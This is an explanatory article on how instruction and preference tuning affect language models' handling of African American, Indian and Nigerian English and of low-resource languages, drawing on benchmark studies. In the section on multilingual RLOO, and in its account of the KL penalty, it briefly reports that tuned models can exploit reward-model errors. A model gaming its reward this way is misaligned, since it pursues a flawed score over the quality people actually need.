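# How preference tuning changes language models' performance on dialects and low-resource languages

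## Dialects, low-resource languages and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a model that can already produce fluent text and adjusts it using judgments about which of two answers is better. This strongly influences how the finished chatbot behaves. The people who make these judgments are seldom representative of chatbot users, and the answers they judge are mostly in standard English. Users also write in African American English (AAE), in Indian or Nigerian English, and in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Researchers have studied, mostly since 2024, whether preference tuning helps models understand these users better and whether it removes prejudice against their way of writing or only hides it.

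### What a dialect is

To linguists, a dialect is a set of features that tend to occur together and that a group of speakers shares, as Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-VALUE*. By this definition everyone speaks a dialect, and the term doesn't imply a rustic or faulty version of a proper language, as it often does in everyday use. Where a dialect ends and a separate language begins is largely a political matter. Swedish and Norwegian count as two languages although their speakers generally understand each other, while the varieties of Chinese are popularly called dialects even though speakers of different varieties may not understand each other.

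That comparison comes from the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). A school board in Oakland, California, had recognised the variety that many of its African American students spoke, and much of the press ridiculed the decision. The linguists replied that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and that it is incorrect to call it "slang", "lazy" or "broken English". They called it African American Vernacular English (AAVE), while other scholars say African American Language (AAL) and the public debate used "Ebonics". Not every Black American speaks it. Rickford notes in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (1997) that its features are more common among working-class speakers, among adolescents and in informal settings.

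The copula, the verb "be" in its linking and auxiliary uses, is the clearest example of what "rule-governed" means. AAE speakers can leave it out, as in "He runnin" for "He is running", but only in some contexts. According to Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, they keep it when it is stressed, negated or in the past tense, when it comes at the end of a phrase, and when its subject is "I". So "How you doin'?" is grammatical in AAE and "What it?" is not. *AAVE/creole copula absence*, a 2009 article in the *Journal of Pidgin and Creole Languages*, confirms that where omission is possible, speakers drop the verb most often before another verb and least often before a noun phrase. Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have comparable rules, which people don't regard as carelessness.

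Habitual "be" marks a distinction that standard English grammar lacks. "He runnin" means that he is running now, whereas "He be runnin" means that he usually or often runs. The *Survey chapter* on African American English in the *Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures* gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is grammatical because the arrangement recurs across many churches. The sentence would be ungrammatical with a singular subject, because a single pool stays in one place.

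Readers who mistake dialect forms for errors will misread them. Rickford presented the sentence "She BIN married", with stress on the second word, to 25 Black and 25 white Americans and asked whether the woman was still married. The sentence means that she is, and has been for a long time. Twenty-three of the Black respondents answered correctly, compared with eight of the white respondents. A language model trained on few such sentences can make the same mistake.

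"Standard" describes a variety's social position, not the quality of its grammar. Deas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, describe the American standard as the form of English that classrooms encourage and teach. Most technical papers call it Standard American English (SAE). Some researchers, including Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) in *Rejected Dialects*, prefer White Mainstream English because they want the name to show whose habits are treated as neutral. Schools and public institutions favour the standard, and Yang (2026) points out in *The Dialect Tax* that this gives its speakers better social and economic chances.

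### Accent, slang and scarce languages

An accent involves only pronunciation, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Someone can speak grammatically standard English with a strong accent. A chatbot that reads only text can still encounter something like an accent, because people sometimes spell words as they pronounce them. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". They found that 30 of them were more common in tweets that their statistical model associated with African American neighbourhoods.

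Slang is a small set of words, usually new and often short-lived. It has no grammar of its own, so people use it with the grammar of whatever variety they speak. AAE has slang, as every variety does, but "He be runnin" contains none.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, so even a language with tens of millions of speakers can be low-resource. Yang's experiments treat French and Chinese as high-resource, Hindi and Polish as medium, and Khmer and Yoruba as low. AAE text is scarce too, but the effect on a model is different. A model with little exposure to Yoruba lacks the vocabulary, while one with little exposure to AAE has already learned nearly all the words, because AAE shares them with SAE, and has to handle unfamiliar grammar and spelling instead. Because the two are so similar, a reader who does not know AAE can mistake it for bad SAE.

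### From pretraining to preference tuning

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. The model is trained on an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet, to predict each next piece from what came before. What the base model has learned about AAE or Yoruba, including attitudes toward their speakers, comes from that text and from developers' choices in selecting it. Ziems, Held and colleagues cite evidence that the filters developers use to clean pretraining text can exclude English dialects other than standard American and British.

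A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), corrects this by training the model further on example requests paired with good answers. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many more. From them the model learns to answer requests, but it also learns what an answer looks like, including the dialect it is written in.

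In the next stage, preference tuning, a person or another AI model sees a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) studies four chat models. Three learned from the judgments of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human judgments. Many papers call instruction tuning and preference tuning together "alignment", though "post-training" is the plainer name.

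In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgments to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write *x* for the request, A and B for the answers, and *r* for the score. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

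The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made.

Two properties of the formula matter for dialect. First, a rater gives one verdict on the whole answer, so correctness, politeness and dialect all feed into a single number. If raters mark down an answer for its grammar, the reward model doesn't record that reason separately. Second, only the differences between scores for answers to the same request count. Adding ten points to every answer to one request changes nothing, so the training data never directly compare an answer to a request written in AAE with an answer to the same request written in SAE.

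The developers then tune the language model itself to earn high scores. They do not let it chase the score without limit, because a reward model is only an approximation and a language model can find odd answers that exploit its errors. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from (normally the instruction-tuned one), *y* is an answer that π produces, and E is the average over requests and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the weight of this divergence relative to the reward, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

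Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the starting model answers a certain request in SAE 90% of the time and in AAE 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the SAE answer one point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a moderate preference, and about a quarter of judgments would favor the AAE answer. At the objective's known optimum, each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(*r*/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The share of AAE answers falls from 10% to about 6% with β at 2 and to 1.5% with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, AAE answers almost disappear. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to answer almost always in SAE.

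Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. If a tuned model is the best possible one for some reward, that reward can be inferred from the model's probabilities. An answer that the tuned model makes much more likely than the starting model did must have had a high reward, so the language model can itself be used to score answers. DPO adjusts the model directly on each pair of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures these changes against the starting model, and β again controls how far the tuned model moves from it. Mire and colleagues use this equivalence to include scores from DPO-tuned models when they test reward models for dialect bias.

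### Where dialect test data come from

A dialect gap is the difference in a model's performance between standard and dialect versions of comparable tasks. To measure it, researchers need dialect text, ideally parallel text, which has the same content in both varieties so that only the form differs. They get dialect text in three ways, all of which have flaws.

One way to obtain dialect text is to collect what speakers themselves say or write. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, draw on the two main collections for African American English (AAE). The Corpus of Regional African American Language contains 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers born between 1890 and 2005. TwitterAAE contains 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013, by users whom a statistical model classified as likely to use AAE. This is the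 most authentic material, but it has no matching standard English version. If a model does worse on it than on news articles, the cause may be the topic or the informality rather than the dialect. The interviews also depend on how someone else transcribed the speech, and the tweets depend on how accurately the statistical model estimated who uses AAE.

Native text also tends to contain fewer dialect features than outsiders expect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that an automatic detector found at least one of five AAE features in 14 of 100 turns by human speakers. Habitual "be", the textbook example, almost never appeared.

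For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 tweets from TwitterAAE in SAE. Later studies have reused these pairs heavily and so share their weaknesses. The researchers chose only tweets that the statistical model rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE, so the sample favors the most marked forms of the dialect. They screened the workers for location and approval rate but not for knowledge of AAE. Self-identified native speakers checked 156 pairs and found the same intent in 90%, so the meaning may have shifted in roughly one pair in ten. The instructions also told workers to translate the n-word but to keep other explicit language. A model that rates an AAE tweet as more offensive than its SAE version may therefore, in some cases, be responding mainly to that word rather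 than to the grammar.

Rule-based conversion goes the other way, using a program to turn SAE into dialect. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 features of AAE, which do not include habitual "be". Each rule finds a grammatical pattern and changes it, so that "He doesn't have a camera" becomes "He don't have no camera". Vocabulary changes come from a word list learned from tweets. Researchers can convert a whole benchmark this way, keep the answer key, and switch features on and off to see which ones cause a model to make errors. Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 converted sentence pairs. A majority accepted at least 91% of the changes made by each of the ten rules tested. Unanimous acceptance was less common, at only 58% for the rule that turns "there is" into "it's" or "dey".

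Multi-VALUE extends the method to 189 features and 50 English dialects, but it leaves out vocabulary, and only one speaker of Urban African American English helped check its rules. It also provides the best measurement of how much conversion distorts results. On a question-answering test, the language model BERT scored 77.2 in SAE and 70.8 on machine-converted Indian English. After Indian English speakers corrected the converted questions, the score was 72.3. Conversion thus inflated the gap from 4.9 points to 6.4, probably because the program inserts more dialect features than people use. Even the corrected questions began as machine output, so the gap on freely written Indian English could be different.

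PhonATe, a tool from Deas and colleagues (2024), adds ten rules that respell words to match AAE pronunciation. According to Mire and colleagues, linguistics students who speak AAE rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues apply PhonATe on top of VALUE and test 17 reward models, which consistently prefer SAE on the converted text but show mixed results on human-written pairs. The human-written pairs also lacked prompts, so naturalness may not fully explain the difference. Still, the preference for SAE deserves less confidence than if it had also held for human-written text.

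### Before and after

Good test data can show that a finished chatbot does worse in AAE, but not why. The gap may date from pretraining, and preference tuning may have widened it, narrowed it or left it unchanged. Yang finds dialect gaps in models at every stage from pretraining to use, but trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments therefore cannot identify where the disparities arise.

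Ryan and colleagues get closer by testing the same model at successive stages. Instruction tuning turned the base model Mistral 7B into OpenChat 3.5, and preference tuning turned OpenChat into Starling, one of the chat models they tested. Any difference between OpenChat and Starling therefore comes from preference tuning, at least with that data and those raters. The same test is impossible for Llama 2 Chat because Meta never released the instruction-tuned version. If a gap widens between its base and chat versions, either stage could be the cause. Only a comparison of the same model before and after a stage shows what that stage did, and many published findings lack one.

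## Whether tuning widens the gap between English dialects

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared how well models handled English from speakers from the United States, India and Nigeria before and after tuning. The base models did about equally well with all three groups on a word-guessing task. After tuning, US English was ahead by as much as 17.1 percentage points. Most of that difference appeared during instruction tuning, and the preference step added little. Later work makes the result harder to interpret because it found that base models are already worse at predicting African American English (AAE) before tuning.

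### Gains, gaps and ratios

Whether tuning widens the gap between dialects depends on how one measures it. Suppose, hypothetically, that tuning raises a model's accuracy from 10% to 60% on questions in Standard American English (SAE) and from 5% to 45% on questions in a dialect. Tuning has helped dialect speakers, but the gap has tripled from 5 to 15 percentage points. Measured as a ratio, however, the gap has narrowed, because dialect speakers used to get half as many correct answers as SAE speakers and now get three quarters as many.

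The conclusion reverses again if we count errors instead of correct answers, because the relative gap then widens. Before tuning, dialect speakers got about 6% more errors than SAE speakers (95 versus 90 per 100 questions). After tuning, they got 38% more (55 versus 40).

Someone deciding whether to use the tuned model cares mainly about their own group's gain, while someone comparing how well the model serves two groups cares about the gap. The ratio of errors becomes important when scores are high, because a 3-point gap can then mean that one group gets a third more errors than the other.

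### The word-guessing experiment

The dialogues that Ryan and colleagues used come from *MD3*, for which Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people playing guessing games over the internet, including a version of the party game Taboo. One player has to get the other to say a secret word without using that word or any of five related ones. The Indian players were native speakers of Telugu, the Nigerian players were native speakers of Yoruba who had grown up with English, and the US players came from the western states.

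Ryan and colleagues kept only the games that the human guesser had won, cut each transcript off just before the winning guess, and had the models supply the secret word. In one US game, the describer mentions a fired company owner whose phones carry the symbol of a bitten fruit, and the answer is Steve Jobs. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

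They ran the test on small open models at each training stage the developers had released. Two of the model lines start from Mistral 7B. One goes through OpenChat to Starling, and the other goes through the instruction-tuned Mistral SFT to the chat model Zephyr. Two more lines start from Llama 2, one ending in Tülu 2 DPO and the other in Llama 2 Chat.

The base models scored about 5% (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral) in every variety. Instruction tuning raised the Mistral scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

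| Instruction-tuning step | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English | US gain minus Indian gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral to OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 | 16.0 |

Scores rose for every dialect, but the gap between them widened. Adding the gains to a starting score of roughly 8% puts Mistral SFT at about 37% for US English, 28% for Nigerian English and 23% for Indian English. The Indian English score went from nearly equal to the US score to about 62% of it, so the gap widened both in points and as a ratio. OpenChat, which had not yet gone through Starling's preference tuning, already had a 16-point difference, close to the reported maximum of 17.1.

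The preference steps changed the scores much less. US English improved significantly from Mistral SFT to Zephyr. No change from OpenChat to Starling was significant, although the Nigerian score fell the most. Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign that preference tuning also adds to the disparity, which is a reasonable reading for Zephyr but a weak one for Starling. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2024), which later adapted the same dialogues, had 414 US games and 212 Indian games left after similar filtering. With samples of that size, a shift of several points can fall within the margin of error.

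Other researchers have cited the result as if it were about preference tuning alone. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that preference tuning creates dialect disparities. The confusion is understandable, because Ryan and colleagues write mostly about "alignment", which covers both preference tuning and the stage before it. But in their results, most of the effect occurs in the earlier stage.

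Yi is also an exception to this pattern. This Chinese model, whose developers used instruction tuning but no preference tuning, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in US English and 2.4 in Nigerian English. Instruction tuning therefore does not always widen the gap with US English, at least for Indian speakers. Qwen, another Chinese model, at first seemed to get worse after tuning, because the chat version had started to explain its guesses and Ryan and colleagues had capped answers at 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a cap of 100 tokens, Qwen improved like most of the other models, and it did best in US English.

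### Whether the base models were really equal

The Qwen episode shows that the test measures the form of an answer as well as comprehension, which matters for the base models too. The prompt explained the game and the answer format but gave base models no solved example to continue, whereas Ryan and colleagues included one in their question-answering test for other languages. A base model that named the right word but then kept writing and used a forbidden one would have failed.

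Scores were also only 5% to 8%, which left little room for a gap to show. Because of this floor effect, a model that fails almost every game in all three varieties will score about the same in each, even if it understands some better than others.

A rough calculation shows how large a dialect gap Mistral's low scores could hide. Suppose Mistral already understood the dialogues as well as OpenChat later did, but gave a usable answer less than one time in five. OpenChat scored about 44% on US games and 28% on Indian games, so Mistral would have scored about 8% and 5%. Ryan and colleagues observed a gap of about 1 point instead of 3, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But if they had around 200 Indian games, a score of 8% has a margin of error of more than 3 points in either direction, so the data can't rule it out.

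Instruction tuning may therefore have exposed a gap left by pretraining. It may instead have created the gap, as Ryan and colleagues conclude, perhaps because the training examples contained little Indian or Nigerian English. Users get the same unequal service either way, but developers would need to change the pretraining text to fix a gap from pretraining and the tuning examples to fix one from instruction tuning.

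### Different games, different clues

Another weakness is that the dialogues are not parallel text. Players in all three countries drew words at random from the same pool, but the words did not suit them equally well. Some came from a list of popular Wikipedia pages, and Eisenstein and colleagues think Western people and places are probably over-represented. US players solved 84% of the word prompts, Indian players 78% and Nigerian players 68%. Nigerian players skipped almost a quarter of the prompts, about twice the share in the other two countries.

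Even among the games that people won, the clues differed across dialects. Indian games took 6.8 turns on average and US games 4.1, which Srirag and colleagues attribute to the US players' greater familiarity with the words. Players also relied on local knowledge. One Nigerian describer led a partner to "science" by mentioning the classes that pupils choose between in "ss1", a stage of secondary school. A model could miss such a clue even if it understood Nigerian grammar.

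Srirag and colleagues tried to separate the effect of dialect from that of the clues by having GPT-4 rewrite the Indian dialogues without dialect features, then testing three chat models on both versions. If dialect features caused the gap, the rewriting should have closed it. When GPT-4 guessed the word freely, it scored 67.8% on US games, 45.6% on Indian games and 45.8% on rewritten Indian games, so the rewriting closed almost none of the gap. It closed 2 points of Llama 3's 17-point gap and 5 points of GPT-3.5's 18-point gap.

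Rewriting helped more when the models chose from a list of all the secret words. GPT-4's score then rose from 72.5% to 77.1%, close to its US score of 78.8%. The researchers also used the conversion program, Multi-VALUE, to add dialect features to US dialogues, which lowered performance somewhat. GPT-4's score for free guessing fell from 67.8% to 60.0%.

These comparisons are approximate because the rewriting and the conversion both failed on some dialogues, which the researchers left out, and the conversion rules tend to insert more dialect features than speakers use. Even so, a large part of the gap in free guessing seems to come from what the players said rather than from their dialect. The same is probably true of some of the 17.1 points.

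### The same problems in two dialects

Parallel text removes the problem of unequal clues. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing tests in their own dialect. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, covers programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Writers with a background in computing rewrote the programming problems. Other AAE speakers checked that the text sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that it kept the original numbers and conditions. Since every problem has a known answer, the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply.

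Across all the models tested, accuracy fell from 59.7% in SAE to 52.9% in AAE. The drop was significant for every model except Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller ones. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and about four fifths of that loss came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other three kinds of problem, it lost between 0.3 and 5 points. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its overall gap shrank to about 4 points.

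To test whether the models do worse on AAE only because it is less predictable, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on AAE. Inserting AAE features by rule lowered accuracy less than the human rewriting did, probably because the rules change only grammar, while the AAE speakers rephrased the problems. For example, where one SAE problem has "encode the answer", the AAE version has "wrap it up".

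"Wrap it up" in that example is less precise, and a person might misunderstand it too. One speaker wrote each AAE version and another checked it, so some rewrites may have lost information that the problem needs. Measuring AAE speakers' accuracy on both versions would show how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from the rewriting.

ReDial also can't show which training stage is responsible, because Lin and colleagues tested only finished models and trained none themselves. They acknowledge that this makes it difficult to compare training methods. Their most suggestive result is that OpenAI's o1 lost only 2.6 points. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and Lin and colleagues infer that such training can reduce the dialect gap without closing it. But o1 also does far more computation per question than GPT-4o, and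 learning to reason is different from learning which of two answers a rater prefers, so the result is weak evidence about preference tuning.

### What base models have already learned

If base models handle all dialects equally, tuning must create the gap. Yang tested that premise for AAE in August 2026, using a corrected version of ReDial and nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The measure is loss, which is what pretraining minimizes. For a text of *n* tokens,

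loss = −(1/*n*) · Σ ln P(next token, given the text before it).

A higher loss means that the model gave the text a lower probability. All nine models had a higher loss on the AAE problems than on the SAE versions, by 0.56 nats on average (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the probability of a typical token was about 1.75 times lower in the AAE text, for example about 11% instead of 20%. Since these are base models, the difference must come from pretraining.

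One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. It keeps common words whole and splits rare spellings, so "building" may be one token while "buildin" becomes two or three. Yang found that AAE tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions with every tokenizer tested. To test whether this causes the errors, Yang fed nine instruction-tuned models the same problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way words are split when the model is used is therefore not the main cause. But the models had learned from ordinary tokens throughout their training, so the tokenizer may still have contributed at that stage.

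Yang also compared what the base models would learn from each version of a problem. During training, each document produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each model parameter. Documents from which a model learns similar things should have gradients that point in similar directions. Yang computed the gradient for each problem, compressed it to 8,192 numbers and measured the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems.

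So for these models, changing the dialect altered the training signal more than changing the subject did. This difference may partly reflect wording alone, because the loss rewards a model for predicting the exact wording, and different wording requires different adjustments. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE problem gave almost the same similarity as AAE (0.36), and alternating capital and small letters gave a lower one (0.29). The unrelated SAE problems also share many stock phrases, which may have made their gradients look alike. Most importantly, the similarity of a pair had almost no correlation with whether a model solved both versions. The test shows that base models treat AAE as unfamiliar text, but it doesn't explain their wrong answers.

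The accuracy results are more direct evidence. On instruction-tuned models from the same three families, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while none of the five kinds of character noise lowered it by more than 1.23. One of the five, deleting 15% of characters, made the text harder for the models to predict than AAE did. As in Lin and colleagues' typing-error test, unfamiliarity alone doesn't account for the loss. But noise is an imperfect comparison because it damages the letters and leaves the sentence structure intact. A human paraphrase into informal SAE would be a better comparison because it would separate the effect of AAE from the effect of rewording a carefully written problem.

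Yang's findings weaken the claim that tuning creates the dialect gap, but they don't refute it. They make it less likely that Ryan and colleagues' base models scored nearly equally across dialects because they understood them equally well. The two studies involve different dialects, although Yang's models also assigned lower probability to machine-converted Indian English than to SAE. They also measure different things, since a base model could predict Indian English badly and still follow a conversation in it. Since Yang trained no models, the gradients show only what a training step would do to a finished base model. Varying the amount of dialect text in pretraining, or in the instruction examples, could show how much each contributes to the errors.

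### Newer models and later comparisons

The gap persists in models newer than those of 2024. Yang tested eight instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the corrected ReDial, and all of them scored 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in AAE than in SAE. The table compares some of these results with earlier ones from Lin and colleagues. All the models reasoned step by step. The last column gives the number of errors in AAE per 100 errors in SAE.

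| Model | ReDial version | SAE accuracy | AAE accuracy | Gap in points, rounded | AAE errors per 100 SAE errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | original | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4 | 124 |
| o1 | original | 89.2% | 86.6% | 3 | 124 |
| Llama 3 8B | corrected | 55.9% | 50.2% | 6 | 113 |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3 | 135 |

GPT-5.5 is fairer than Llama 3 8B when judged by the gap in points, but less fair when judged by the relative increase in errors, because it makes so few mistakes in SAE that 3 extra points amount to a third more failures. An AAE speaker would still do much better with GPT-5.5. The two versions of the benchmark differ in wording and instructions, so small differences between the older and newer rows mean little.

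None of these tests follows one model through its training. Kou and colleagues (October 2026) did this for ten lines of open models, such as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, comparing each stage with the one before it. But they measured whether replies take on the user's variety of English, not whether the model understands the request. *DiaLLM* (July 2026) also reports results by stage, but it measures the density of dialect features in the output of its own models, which were trained on dialect data. A model can understand AAE and still answer in SAE, so neither result settles whether comprehension gaps grow.

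Kou and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 2 7B already matched British spelling more readily than it matched AAE grammar. Tuning made the model match all the varieties less often, but their ranking stayed the same. The inequality in the style of replies therefore existed before post-training, which bears on the floor effect.

Researchers could run the missing test of comprehension on the models Ryan and colleagues used. They could give human-written parallel problems, such as ReDial's, to the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the same model, adding a few solved examples for the base version to show the expected form of answer. If the dialect gap were already present in the base model, pretraining would be the main cause. If it appeared only after instruction tuning, Ryan and colleagues' conclusion would have much stronger support.

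## What tuning in English does to low-resource languages

Developers tune most chat models mainly on English, but this often improves the models in other languages too. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's performance in another. When a model already knows a language reasonably well, English preference tuning modestly improves its performance in that language, and adding data in a few more languages can improve it further. English tuning can also make models worse, most visibly when a model starts answering in English to a user who wrote in Korean or Arabic.

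### Why training in one language can help another

A model pretrained on many languages uses largely the same parameters for all of them, and sentences that mean the same thing in two languages tend to produce similar patterns of activity inside it. Training the model on English examples to answer a question instead of continuing with another question changes parameters that it also uses for Hindi, so it becomes more likely to answer Hindi questions too.

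Transfer from English tuning works for skills that are much the same in every language, such as following a format or finding the relevant sentence in a passage. It cannot supply words and grammar that the model never learned. A model pretrained on almost no Yoruba may learn from English what a good answer contains and still be unable to write one in Yoruba.

Because languages share a model's parameters, a change that improves English may also disrupt another language. If the tuning data contain no examples in that language, training doesn't correct the damage. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Unwanted behaviors can also transfer along with useful skills. A model can learn from English-only data to answer everything in English, just as it picks up the dialect of its example answers.

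### Nine languages before and after tuning

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues looked for such effects in the small open models they had used for English dialects. They chose nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. One test, Belebele, has multiple-choice questions about short passages, with the same questions in every language, and a model only has to favor the right letter. In the other, TyDiQA, the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph and write it out.

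Reading comprehension on Belebele improved significantly in most languages and never fell significantly. Question answering on TyDiQA improved in most languages for Tülu 2 DPO and Starling, but Zephyr did significantly worse than its base model in six of the nine languages. Bengali scores fell for every chat model, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling. Since Zephyr's reading comprehension did not fall significantly, it probably still understood the passages but had become worse at producing the short answers TyDiQA requires.

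The most likely explanation is the instruction data. Tülu's developers set out to train an English assistant, but a language detector identified 13.1% of their roughly 1.3 million examples as being in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. Only 71 examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's instruction data were 99.9% English and contained no Bengali. Starling has the same base model as Zephyr, but its instruction data overlapped with Tülu's, and like Tülu it improved in most languages.

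This pattern is persuasive but not conclusive, because Ryan and colleagues compared released models whose data differed in other ways too. Retraining Tülu without its non-English examples would test this directly. The evidence again points largely to instruction tuning, as it did for the lead US English gained in the word-guessing games. Mistral SFT, the instruction-tuned model that became Zephyr, had already become worse at question answering in most languages.

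### Preference tuning on its own

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of preference tuning by starting from Aya 23 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Cohere. The model supports 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese.

Most of these languages have almost no human preference data, so Cohere's researchers generated their own to train the Aya model. They machine-translated about 50,000 English requests and got an answer to each from two other Cohere models. One model answered directly in the target language, while the other answered in English and its answer was then machine-translated. A reward model ranked each pair and placed the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the pairs trained Aya, among other things, to avoid "translationese", the stilted style typical of translated text.

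The researchers compared DPO, which learns from these fixed pairs, with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO is a form of RLHF in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo judged each tuned model's answers against those of the original Aya on 200 requests per language. Because it could call a tie, the table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, averaged over all 23 languages.

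| Preference data | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 requests | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 requests | +4.7 | +18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 requests | +9.9 | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 requests | +11.2 | +16.4 |

Tuning on English preference data alone improved performance in the other 22 languages by an average of 2.0 points with DPO and 7.3 with RLOO. English itself gained 18.5 points with DPO, which widened its advantage over the other languages. With RLOO, English gained 9.0 points, close to the average gain elsewhere. Each English figure is based on 200 requests and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so this difference between the methods is only suggestive.

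The five-language data consisted of English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the 18 languages missing from it, RLOO gained 19.4 points and DPO gained 3.8. Adding those 18 languages to the data did not improve RLOO further on these requests, but it did on a summarization test. DPO kept improving with more languages and more examples. However, when the total stayed at 50,000 requests, DPO's gain in English shrank from 18.5 points to 8.0 because pairs in other languages replaced most of the English ones.

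Tuning did little harm to other abilities. Accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and to 35.1% with RLOO, and scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by 0.3 points or less. More worryingly, when RLOO was used with the largest data set, answers got markedly worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model.

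Speakers of these languages might find the gains smaller than the evaluation suggests. The evaluation used GPT-4 Turbo instead of human judges, and Aya's reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of answer pairs, so training tended to favor the same answers as the evaluation. Aya's pretraining and instruction tuning had also covered all 23 languages. The experiment is good evidence that preference tuning transfers between languages a model has already learned, but it leaves open whether English judgments can help with a language that barely appears in the model's training data.

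### Translated data

Developers who have no preference data in a language often translate it from English. In principle, translation errors should do less harm in preference tuning than in instruction tuning, where the model learns to reproduce mistranslated answers. DPO compares two answers to the same request, so a clumsy translation of the request affects both alike.

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested this idea on two chat models, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. They translated 20,000 English requests into six European languages and had each model write 64 answers to every request. A reward model trained only on English preferences scored the answers. They used the top-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, which gives a clear contrast without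 using the worst answer.

Across seven languages, including English, DPO changed the models' average scores on comprehension, knowledge and reasoning tests by between −1.3 and +3.6 points. Instruction tuning on the translated examples lowered almost all of these scores, by as much as 11.3 points in Italian.

Translation may not be the main reason for that difference. The researchers used a learning rate 40 times higher for instruction tuning than for DPO, and larger steps overwrite more of what a model has already learned. When they trained the models to imitate their own top-scoring answers, which were not translations, scores still fell in most cases. This suggests that the method or the step size may have contributed as much as the quality of the translations.

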